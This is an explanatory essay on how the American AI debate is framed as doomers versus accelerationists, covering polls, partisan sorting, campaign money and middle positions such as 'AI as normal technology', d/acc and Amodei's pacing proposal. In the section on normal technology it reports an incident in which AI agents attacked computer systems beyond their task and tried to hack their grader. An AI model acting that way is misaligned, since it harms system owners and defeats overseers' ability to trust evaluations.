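Americans also distinguish between uses of AI when pollsters ask about specific tasks. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. Of the tasks listed, respondents were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to AI deciding on insurance claims. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with the use of AI in tasks like diagnosis and treatment. About half thought AI would damage the relationship between patients and doctors, but about three in ten thought it could make care easier to get.

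So the affect heuristic probably has the most influence when the question is about "AI" in general. A person asked whether she is for or against AI has no specific use to picture, such as handling an insurance claim or translating a conversation, so she relies on a general feeling.

### News stories about two camps

Journalists often pose the question in that general way. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used software to find the main topics in millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts about AI from 2018 to 2024. They also interviewed 57 people who worked in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after ChatGPT had brought the subject to public attention. They were looking for frames, ready-made ways of interpreting a subject, much like the "packages" that Gamson and Modigliani found in coverage of nuclear power.

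They found three large arguments over frames. The first is over whether experts design AI from the top down or it emerges when companies add enough computing power. The second is over whether an AI is a passive tool or has something like a mind, the question behind Andreessen's comparison with a toaster. The third is over how to use AI, especially whether to speed up its development or slow it down. Only the third is the argument between accelerationists and doomers, although it draws on the other two.

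Anthis and colleagues think people rely on frames because new information about AI arrives very fast and because they have to explain AI to colleagues and relatives, decide who is to blame when it does harm, and trade one goal off against another. They warn that this reliance makes nuanced positions hard to promote. Their explanation fits the timed experiment, in which people relied more on a general feeling when they had less time, although people reading the news are not limited to five seconds per article.

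The press does print other stories. Gilardi and others, cited by Anthis and colleagues, proposed that AI news contains four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate harm to society, and a balance of risks. Only the first two correspond to the poles. An older study by Fast and Horvitz covered 30 years of *The New York Times* and found growing concern about losing control of AI, along with hope for benefits in fields such as healthcare. Content analysis measures what newspapers print, but readers may remember only the dramatic part.

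According to Quartz, two narratives dominate technology news and drown out researchers who study how AI systems actually behave. These researchers expect AI to be important but ordinary, a view that lacks "the dramatic appeal of salvation or extinction". This is a journalist's impression rather than a count, but it is plausible, because an editor with room for one guest will find it easier to interest an audience in someone who makes dramatic predictions than in someone who has spent two years measuring errors in hospital software.

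In September 2026, the news agency AFP gave a good example of the two-sided story in its guide to the "AI wars", which eNCA ran as *Doomers and boosters* (2026). It has sections for doomers and accelerationists, and a short one for a cautious middle. It lists both Amodei and Yudkowsky as doomers, although they want very different policies. It also describes the OpenAI crisis of 2023 as a coup led by "safety-focused colleagues", an explanation that OpenAI's own review had already rejected.

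Stories like this may affect what readers think about each other more than what they think about AI. In work published in 2016, the political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Neil Malhotra found that news stories about divisions among American voters led readers to exaggerate those divisions. The readers' own opinions on the issues became more moderate, but they disliked the other party more. The result may not carry over to AI, where most people don't belong to a camp. If it does, AFP's guide would lead readers to think that other people had become doomers or boosters, without turning the readers themselves into either.

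That belief could matter even if it were false. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, applies to AI the old sociological idea that people can make their interpretation of a situation come true by acting on it. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. He argues that rival interpretations of AI can likewise turn into coalitions and policy demands, and then provoke opposing coalitions. A legislator who believes that everyone is either for or against AI might look for allies on one side and drop a bill that would have appealed to both. Jedlička offers no data for his theory, but the political money that has entered the argument since 2025 looks a lot like what he describes.

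### Who gains from an extreme

Accelerationists tend to have money in AI. Besides Andreessen and Jensen Huang, AFP's guide lists Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator and argues that small companies cannot afford to comply with safety rules. All three stand to earn more if governments accept the view that AI will save us.

Accelerationists say that alarm can be profitable too, and still repeat Andreessen's charge that some supporters of AI regulation are "bootleggers" who stand to make money from it. Whether they are right depends on the rule. A licence that costs every developer $10 million would protect large companies from smaller competitors. A rule that applies only to developers above a certain size would instead cost Anthropic money and exempt most of Tan's start-ups.

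Both sides have put money into elections. In the United States, political action committees (PACs) raise and spend money to influence who wins. eNCA reports that Andreessen and his allies "lavishly fund" PACs that support lawmakers who promote the growth of AI, and that Anthropic leads an effort to match them. The best-known committee on Andreessen's side, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including his firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Both sides continued to raise money after that.

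The donors behind the two funds disagree about how strictly governments should regulate an industry that both belong to. This is different from the disagreement between the rescue and extinction positions, and Anthropic is not paying for a campaign to ban frontier models. But voters who see attack advertisements from both funds may well conclude that the debate has only two sides, and a candidate who wants strict rules for face recognition and funding for medical AI has no obvious donor.

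Another charge, made by Bender and other ethics researchers since 2023, is that talk of danger helps sell AI. A chief executive who warns that his company's product could overthrow governments is also telling investors that it is extremely powerful. Quartz makes the same charge against both extremes, arguing that each justifies an extreme response, either giving AI laboratories huge sums of money or exempting them from oversight. Describing AI as a technology that will take decades to pay off wouldn't help companies raise billions this quarter.

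But many of the people who give the warnings have no AI to sell. Yudkowsky has argued his case for two decades, starting long before anyone could buy a chatbot subscription. Bengio is an academic, and Hinton no longer works for Google. The warnings have also worked badly as advertising to the public. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, reports a Pew survey in which only 9% of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI.

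That last reply has a weakness, because such advertising might be aimed at investors and large companies, who could be impressed by a warning that frightens everybody else. To settle this, researchers would need to know whether investment or sales rise after an executive talks about catastrophe. Even if they do, the warning might still be sincere, and it might be correct.

Reputation probably works in a similar way to money, though it is harder to measure. A researcher known for one forecast gets invitations to defend it, and will disappoint her hosts if she has changed her mind. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, has spent years dismissing their warnings. AFP groups him with the accelerationists for this reason, although a person can think extinction is far-fetched and still want strict rules on AI in hiring.

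### Has AI become a party issue?

Political scientists call it sorting when people's separate opinions come to line up with their group membership, so that one predicts the others. This can happen without anyone becoming more extreme. In a town of 100 voters, half of them worried about AI, two parties might each have 25 worried members and 25 unworried ones. If the worried voters all move to one party and the unworried voters to the other, half the town is still worried, but the parties now disagree completely about AI. More often, voters keep their party and adopt its leaders' opinions.

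If AI were a fully sorted issue, you could tell what an American thought about it from her party alone. You could also predict the rest of her opinions about AI from any one of them, and she would know which party agreed with her.

In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats by about 15 percentage points, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). In *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, Anderson and Bishop (2025) found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. In the results Pew published in September 2026, the share was 49% among Republicans but had risen to 56% among Democrats.

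The parties' reversal on AI within five years looks more like a response to who holds power and which companies they favour than a product of either party's deeper beliefs. Axios (2026) notes that Democrats became more sceptical of AI companies over the two years in which the White House changed hands. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026.

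Trust in regulation has followed a similar course. In 2025, 54% of Republicans but 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Mahoning Matters. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats were still more doubtful the following February. A Democrat who distrusts the Trump administration with everything will also distrust it with AI, so her answer reflects her view of the government more than her view of the technology.

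The apparent size of the party gap depends on the question. The Pew figures can be compared with two YouGov polls and one from Reuters/Ipsos. YouGov asked in May about the pace of AI development (YouGov, 2026) and in September how serious the risks are (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). Reuters/Ipsos asked 4,531 people about the threat to jobs, as da Costa reports in *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*.

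| Opinion | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew, in Roser | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| AI development is moving too fast | YouGov, May 2026 | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| Concerned about the threat to jobs | Reuters/Ipsos, in da Costa | 61% | 47% | 14 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |

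The September gap is by far the largest. This may be because the question asked for a strong opinion, and partisans often differ more in how strongly they feel than in which way they lean. Republicans may also have taken their cue from Trump, who rejected an AI slowdown less than a week before YouGov did its interviews between 18 and 21 September. A pollster would have to ask the same question before and after such a statement to find out whether it changed opinion.

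Even a gap of 24 points is far from full sorting, where you could always predict someone's view from their party. Suppose you meet equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and have to guess whether each one thinks the risks are very serious. If you always guess "no", you will be right 59% of the time. Guessing "yes" for every Democrat and "no" for every Republican raises that only to 62%.

People's opinions about AI don't closely match their use of it either. Democrats worry about AI more than Republicans do, but they also use it more at work: 30.1% reported frequent use in early 2026, against 25% of Republicans. *The Politics of AI*, an analysis of Gallup's surveys of American workers, attributes this difference to education and occupation. When the analysis adjusts for education, the gap is no longer statistically significant. When it also adjusts for occupation and industry, Republicans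 are the heavier users.

Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of Americans still agree with neither party on AI policy. On crime, where the parties have had decades to stake out positions, 43% agree with Republicans and 29% with Democrats, leaving at most 28% who side with neither. The parties' voters also often agree on specific AI proposals. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports surveys in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, in which large majorities of both Democrats and Republicans wanted a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI.

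The gap between the parties could change quickly. In October 2025, *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) predicted that it would widen, partly because some politicians had taken up AI much faster than others. Sanders and Schneier noted that Trump had posted AI-generated pictures of himself as the pope on official White House accounts. The gap on Pew's main question then grew from one point to seven in a year. The industry's campaign money may slow this trend, because Andreessen and his allies support both Democrats and Republicans, and a donor who needs votes from both parties has little to gain if one turns against AI.

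## How many positions are there, and what lies between the poles?

In September 2026, two press guides described the AI debate differently. AFP's guide, which eNCA carried, sorts people into doomers, accelerationists and a "cautious middle". NPR's guide rejects the idea that the debate is a clash between two sides.

AFP's middle group contains OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all talk about safety while staying on good terms with Washington. It is an odd group, because we can infer little about what the companies believe from how they handle politics. AFP has no category for people whose main complaint is about AI products already on sale.

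Dario Amodei is the hardest person to place at either pole. AFP treats him as the leading doomer inside the industry and adds that critics call him a hypocrite because his company builds frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) quotes him as putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, and as saying that otherwise it will go "really, really great". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, a prediction that would fit Marc Andreessen's optimism. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he tells readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he partly means the belief that disaster is inevitable.

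Many others are in his position. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. They build the technology and worry about losing control of it, so each of them would fit both of AFP's categories.

### Five questions and one line

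Suppose you ask everyone in the debate five yes-or-no questions. Will superintelligence come soon? Can its makers control it? Is AI already doing serious harm? Do institutions, such as hospitals and courts, set the pace of change? Should development slow down? There are 32 possible sets of answers.

A single line from optimist to pessimist can hold only six combinations of answers to five yes-or-no questions. Each question has one point on the line where the answer switches between yes and no. These five points divide the line into six stretches, and everyone within a stretch gives the same five answers.

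Here is how five well-known people might answer. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about AI products that do not work. Timnit Gebru co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper.

| | Superintelligence soon? | Controllable? | Present harms grave? | Institutions set the pace? | Slow down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
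| Dario Amodei | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Arvind Narayanan | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Timnit Gebru | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these answers are debatable. Andreessen's first "no" rests on his remark that utopians and doomers both expect change too quickly. Amodei and Yudkowsky don't deny that AI does harm now, but they worry far more about future harm. Gebru's last "yes" is based on her telling a WIRED conference in 2021 that AI needed to slow down.

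Amodei fits badly into AFP's boxes but quite well on the line. He belongs between Andreessen and Yudkowsky, and differs from Yudkowsky only on whether anyone can control a superintelligence. Narayanan is harder to place. He agrees with Andreessen about everything except present harms, and since the first three people in the table all answer "no" to that question, he can only go at the far end, beyond Andreessen. That would make him the most extreme optimist of the five, though he is known for exposing useless AI products. Gebru has no place on the line. Her answer on present harms would put her at the same end as Narayanan, but people at that end do not want to slow down, and she does.

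The questions about present harms and slowing down have four possible pairs of answers, and each pair has a supporter: Andreessen answers no and no, Yudkowsky no and yes, Narayanan yes and no, and Gebru yes and yes. A single line can hold at most three of these pairs, however it is drawn, because each answer switches at one point along the line and two switching points make only three stretches.

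There are fewer than 32 positions in practice, because some answers make others more likely. Someone who thinks superintelligence is close and uncontrollable will usually want to slow AI development, unless they are one of the few people who would be happy for machines to replace us.

### Three sides at the Munk Debate

In June 2023, the Munk Debate's organisers fitted such people into two teams. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued for it. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies how much AI systems really understand, argued against it.

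That second team puzzled one writer on the forum LessWrong, who responded with a 2023 post titled *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*. Both speakers made strong arguments, but these did not fit together. LeCun talked about the enormous good AI could do and treated its dangers as engineering problems. Mitchell doubted that AI could become an existential threat any time soon and worried more about lost jobs and disinformation. The writer concluded that the debate had three sides: doomers, boosters and "realists", who worry mainly about what powerful people will do with AI.

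With three sides, any two can agree against the third, depending on the question. Doomers and realists agree that boosters play down serious risks. Realists and boosters agree that talk of extinction is a distraction. Boosters and doomers agree that AI is advancing extremely fast and might match human abilities within a few years, which realists deny. A viewer who hears Mitchell side with LeCun on one question and later with Yudkowsky on another could easily think she had changed her mind.

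The agreement between boosters and doomers is the most important one for the two-sided story. Both assume that a machine of immense power is on its way, so that the future depends mainly on what it does. If you accept this, the obvious thing to ask is whether the machine will save us or kill us. Someone who rejects the premise has no reason to choose either answer. (Andreessen fits this description less well than he did in 2023.)

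Commenters soon found people who did not fit the three groups. One pointed out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind believe AI is risky but will save us all "if we get it right", which is neither the booster's view nor the doomer's. The same commenter thought Bengio worried about both extinction and concentrated power. The author accepted that the three groups classify arguments better than they classify people.

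Others counted three positions at about the same time. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023) found "at least three extremes", including the firmly negative stance of Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Triad Dialogue Across Differences* brings together "accelerationists, safetyists, and skeptics".

Three groups explain a debate among experts, but American politics needs more. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, describes an AI safety tribe, an ethics tribe and the accelerationists, and then two rival groups around Donald Trump. The "Tech Right", with Andreessen and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, wants fast development and little regulation. The "MAGA base", with Steve Bannon, distrusts big technology companies and worries about jobs, children and religious values. (Justen discloses that his employer receives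 money from a large funder of AI safety work.)

In July 2025 Sacks and his allies tried to get Congress to punish states that regulated AI. Bannon and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul campaigned against the measure, as did Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, and it lost by 99 votes to 1. These opponents do not share a forecast about AI and probably could not agree on much else, but they all objected to this one clause.

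### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known alternative to the premise of imminent superintelligence. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will change society about as slowly as earlier technologies did. The word doesn't mean minor, since they call electricity and the internet normal too. They offer this view as a description of AI now, a prediction for the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

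The argument starts by dividing "AI progress" into four stages: researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people decide to use the products, and use spreads through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit. A laboratory might improve a model in weeks, but before the model helps patients, someone has to build it into medical records software, and a hospital has to buy the software, retrain its staff and settle who is liable when it misses a tumour. Electric power followed this pattern. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until decades later, when they had redesigned their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the big effects of AI to take decades as well.

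They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. In the future they imagine, AI is far more advanced than today's, and supervising it makes up a growing part of human work. They advise governments to gather better evidence and build resilience, society's ability to absorb a shock and recover. They warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would do great damage if AI turned out to be normal. For example, a law that allowed only three companies to run powerful models would give those companies a lot of power, whether or not it prevented a takeover.

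Slow adoption offers less protection in AI research, because a hospital takes years to adopt a new model but the laboratory that built it can use it the day it is ready. Amodei argues that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mostly because it increasingly helps to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. A system can also be dangerous without being widely adopted. Amodei's example is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and also tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

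In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) answer the first half of this. They say they take recursive self-improvement seriously and want to measure it. They argue that AI has improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to check, and much less at open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is useful evidence about the agents they tested, but it doesn't show how long the gap will last. They plan to repeat the test as models improve. They have less to offer on rogue agents. Resilience would limit the damage from a swarm like the one in Amodei's example, but whether it would do so enough depends on how capable the swarm is, which the two sides disagree about.

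This forecast falls between AI as a passing fad and AI as the end of the human era. It is also a mixed judgement, with large benefits alongside familiar evils such as inequality. Narayanan and Kapoor call it their median expectation but give no probabilities.

The 2026 essay, which launches a nonprofit called STABL, places the position on a chart with two axes. The vertical axis is how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis is how seriously they take bottlenecks, the obstacles between a new capability and its effects in the world. People at the top left expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI chief executives there, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who think the main way to keep society safe is to slow AI down. People at the bottom right treat existing professions and rules as fixed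 and want AI to fit around them. STABL's founders put themselves at the top right and think too few others are there.

Their example is medicine. People at the top left predict that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases. People at the bottom right reply that discovering drugs is not the main obstacle, because clinical trials take years with or without AI. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but think the next question is whether people can make trials faster without making them more dangerous, perhaps by doing some of the testing in computer simulations.

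The chart explains better than a line does why the rescue and extinction positions have so much in common. But it favors the position of Kapoor and colleagues, because both axes measure how seriously a person takes something important, so the top right is bound to look like the sensible corner. It also makes some people's views look simpler than they are. Kapoor and colleagues use Amodei's prediction of a century of progress in a few years as an example of the top-left view, in which the machine decides everything. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices" of the people who build and govern it, which conflicts with that view.

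### AI as social technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi reject the shared premise more completely. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they trace it to 1990s science fiction, especially Vernor Vinge's novels and essays predicting a "Singularity". In that story, machines suddenly become much cleverer than humans, who then either die out or become like gods. Farrell and Shalizi complain that this myth is at least twenty years older than the large language models people now apply it to.

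They think it is a category error to see these models as agents in the making, with goals of their own. They compare them to markets, bureaucracies and democracy, which they call social technologies because each is a systematic way of reorganising relations between people. When you buy coffee, the price reflects decisions by thousands of growers and drinkers you will never meet. A language model does something similar with writing. If a tenant asks a chatbot to help her complain about a broken boiler, the letter it produces draws on letters that other people once wrote, so she is dealing indirectly with those people as well as with a machine. Researchers with access to the model and its training text can sometimes trace an answer back to particular sources.

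Social scientists spent two centuries working out how markets and bureaucracies enriched some people and ruined others. Farrell and Shalizi want them to work with computer scientists to do the same for AI. They joke that the Singularity already happened in the Industrial Revolution, which transformed human life more messily than any novelist imagined.

However, an idea isn't false just because it comes from science fiction. Jules Verne wrote about long submarine voyages before any navy could make one. The comparison with libraries and markets also seems to fit a chatbot that drafts letters better than a swarm of agents breaking into computers. Those agents may have created relations between their users and the authors of their training text, but the break-ins were a more urgent problem for the people who owned the computers.

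Farrell and Shalizi could reply that institutions also do things that none of their members intend. A bank run can destroy a sound bank although no depositor wants that, and we can explain it without supposing that the run has a mind. This is a good answer to anyone who imagines a wicked machine, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky. MIRI's definition of a goal does not require a mind either, and a social technology that nobody can switch off would be frightening even without one.

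They say the consequences of AI are impossible to predict, so they don't forecast a moderate outcome. Their position is a middle ground only in the sense that it is a mixed judgement, in which imperfect machines are used in imperfect institutions and some people benefit. They limit it to large language models and exclude systems such as those that predict protein shapes, although people who quote it sometimes apply it to all AI.

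### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published an essay called *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, a few weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed with Andreessen that technology has done people enormous good and that people die when it is delayed, but he disagreed that every technology deserves the same push. He wanted to speed up inventions that make it easier to protect people, rather than those that make it easier to attack them. He called this "d/acc", where the *d* stands mainly for "defensive", though he also allows "decentralised" and "democratic".

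Better ventilation in offices and schools is a simple example. It slows the spread of every airborne disease, including one designed with the help of AI, and it is useless as a weapon. Software that engineers can mathematically prove secure has the same advantage. Buterin prefers such measures to a central authority with power over all AI because he fears what that authority might do. He often cites Switzerland, whose mountains helped its people defend themselves without conquering anyone else.

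He put the chance of AI destroying humanity at about 10%, a middling forecast. His policy is more strictly a middle position than most of the others, because it separates technologies by what they do and favors speeding up only some of them.

Applying it raises two problems. First, many AI capabilities serve both attack and defence. A model that finds security holes for a company to repair will also find them for a thief, who needs only one. Second, if MIRI is right that a superintelligent system would defeat any human defence, measures such as better ventilation will not protect anyone from it.

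On the first problem, Buterin can say that it matters who gets a tool first. If software companies can scan their own code with a new model a few months before everybody else gets it, defenders start with an advantage. Buterin, who calls himself a techno-optimist, partly conceded the second problem. In a January 2025 follow-up, he considered what to do if superintelligence came within a few years, too soon for defences to catch up. He suggested making people legally liable for the harm their AI does and, if that looked too weak, building the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. The computing power proposal is close to MIRI's "off switch".

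### Pacing the frontier

Amodei calls his approach "a middle way". He argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, and that building it too fast would be reckless. He thinks the pause people asked for in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, there is something to study, and he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

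In November 2026 Amodei made a more specific proposal, for a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, admit independent evaluators as though they were employees, observe a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development more generally. Under the speed limit, the most novel part, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version on its own.

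He also explains why a company so worried about AI builds it. He thinks careful builders can make the chance of disaster very small, so he rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He also argues that a leading company can influence its rivals' safety practices. Many people join Anthropic because of some safety practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few people have done so. He admits that leading also speeds up the whole field.

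He has critics on every side. Sacks, by then Trump's former adviser, told the companies that they were free to slow down but should ask for nothing in return. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks wants product liability to discipline AI companies, rather than a system of government approval. Liability works well for a faulty toaster because the manufacturer can pay for the damage. It works less well for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and it cannot work for one that kills everyone.

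Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but points out that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He is especially doubtful about the embedded evaluators. Amodei had cited the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that these supervisors have power only because the government requires them to be there. He argues that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will sooner or later apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron. Amodei has met part of this objection by asking for a legal requirement, but somebody would still have to decide who pays the evaluators, and how much.

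People closer to the extinction position think Amodei's plan is far too weak. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei suggesting 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) and concluded that the driver needs to stop.

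*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate how much time the measures would gain, and the table combines their estimates. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members have also written a joint essay with Narayanan and Kapoor. Anthropic has put off pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, by six weeks for its next model.

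| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do all AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do all AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
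| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

The delays are short because a company that can't use its newest model for research carries on with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. If Amodei needs at least a year, a delay of 126 days gives him about a third of it. The two sets of figures are not independent, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland also stresses that his estimates are very uncertain. Still, research would continue on the older model whatever the exact numbers, which suggests that Amodei's waiting period would have to be much longer to give him the time he wants.

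Amodei can answer that he called the 14 days a first small step and that his proposed agency could extend the wait. Lifland agrees that the practice has some value. His main disagreement is that he thinks learning how to make superintelligence safe will take many years. He doesn't think the United States is that far ahead of China, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and development while the two countries try to negotiate a slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is neither possible nor desirable.

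So "a middle way" fairly describes his policy, which is strict about frontier models but still lets companies build them. He also sees great good and great harm in AI. But his forecast is mostly about extremes. He gave destruction a moderate probability, 10% to 25%, and expected something close to the opposite extreme if things went well. The forecast hardly includes a normal, slightly disappointing future in which AI turns out like electricity.

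### AI as mostly hype

The last group thinks all the others are too impressed by AI. It includes some of the ethics researchers, and one of its best-known members is the novelist and technology writer Cory Doctorow. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* discusses his speech "The Reverse-Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI", which he published in December 2025.

Doctorow starts with investors, who pay high prices for technology shares because they expect growth. A company that already dominates its market therefore needs a new story about where growth will come from. The current story is that AI will do the work of expensive employees. He argues that AI cannot do your job, but that a salesman may convince your boss to replace you with it anyway.

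A centaur, in this sense, is a person who gets help from a machine, and a reverse centaur is a person who has to help a machine. A hospital with ten radiologists could buy AI to give every scan a second look, which would catch more tumours and cost more money. Or it could dismiss nine of them and have the tenth approve the machine's findings all day, too fast to check them carefully. She would get the blame when the machine missed a tumour. Doctorow thinks companies are betting on the second version because only that one saves wages.

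Transformer accuses critics on the left of confusing dislike of AI with disbelief in it. People can hate AI and still need to take it seriously, and those who dismiss it give up any influence over it. The evidence against them has also grown. AI now does most of the programming at the leading companies, and Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years earlier it could barely write a coherent line of code. He has a commercial interest in AI, but the claim that these models merely imitate competence is now very hard to defend.

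"Hype" can also mean that sellers promise more than they deliver, which can happen even with a very capable product. British investors lost fortunes on railway shares in the 1840s, although the trains were real and still run. A model that writes excellent code may be a poor substitute for a radiologist, and a hospital can dismiss nine radiologists before it finds out. This part of Doctorow's argument holds through most improvements in AI because it is about what employers do with a machine. It would fail only if the machine could do the whole job, and in that case the nine radiologists would still lose their jobs.

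These critics are often called moderates because they reject both slogans, but they expect less of the technology than anyone else here and are among the harshest judges of the industry. They come closest to the middle ground on policy. Doctorow expects useful tools, such as free software that transcribes speech on an ordinary laptop, to outlive the bubble, and he does not want to ban them.

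## What do the public and AI researchers believe?

The people who hold these positions mostly argue about AI for a living. Polls record what everyone else thinks, and the results depend partly on which answers people can choose from.

In November 2026 Roser, who founded the website Our World in Data, compared five American surveys about AI. He included only surveys that had recruited people at random, because polls that anyone can join online are sometimes very inaccurate. One such online poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a random sample, 3% did.

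When Pew asked people in June 2026 whether they were more concerned than excited about AI, more excited than concerned, or equally both, 37% chose "equally both". Gallup and Bentley University's business survey also offers a middle answer, and Roser found that only 9% of its respondents chose the positive one. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten think AI does more harm than good, so about half the respondents took neither side. Quinnipiac University's September poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked a similar question about people's day-to-day lives, but its results have no middle category. The table adds a survey that the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) carried out in February and March.

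| Survey in 2026 | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive | Neither, or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, in Roser | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| Bentley-Gallup, in Roser and Semafor | Whether AI does more harm or good | Nearly 40% | 9% | About half |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Impact on the United States over ten years | 42% | 17% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac University | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 53% | 34% | 13% |

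The country looks more evenly divided when polls offer no middle answer. Pew found nearly six worried people for every enthusiast, while Quinnipiac found about three for every two. Some of the difference may come from the wording, since someone might expect AI to help with their own paperwork and still expect it to harm the country. But if the Gallup and Quinnipiac samples are comparable, people in the middle choose "good" more often than "harm" when they have to pick one.

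Still, Americans are more negative than positive about AI in all of these surveys and in the others in Roser's comparison. A reporter who describes them as evenly split between hope and fear is wrong. The difference is larger among people with strong feelings. In an Ipsos survey from October, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

The lean toward concern has also grown since Pew first asked its question in 2021. Concerned people then outnumbered excited ones by about two to one, though the wording was slightly different. Gallup (2026), however, found that attitudes improved for two years before cooling in 2026, most of all among young adults. Nearly half of Americans aged 18 to 29 now think AI does more harm than good, although young people are often its heaviest users.

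### One scale or two

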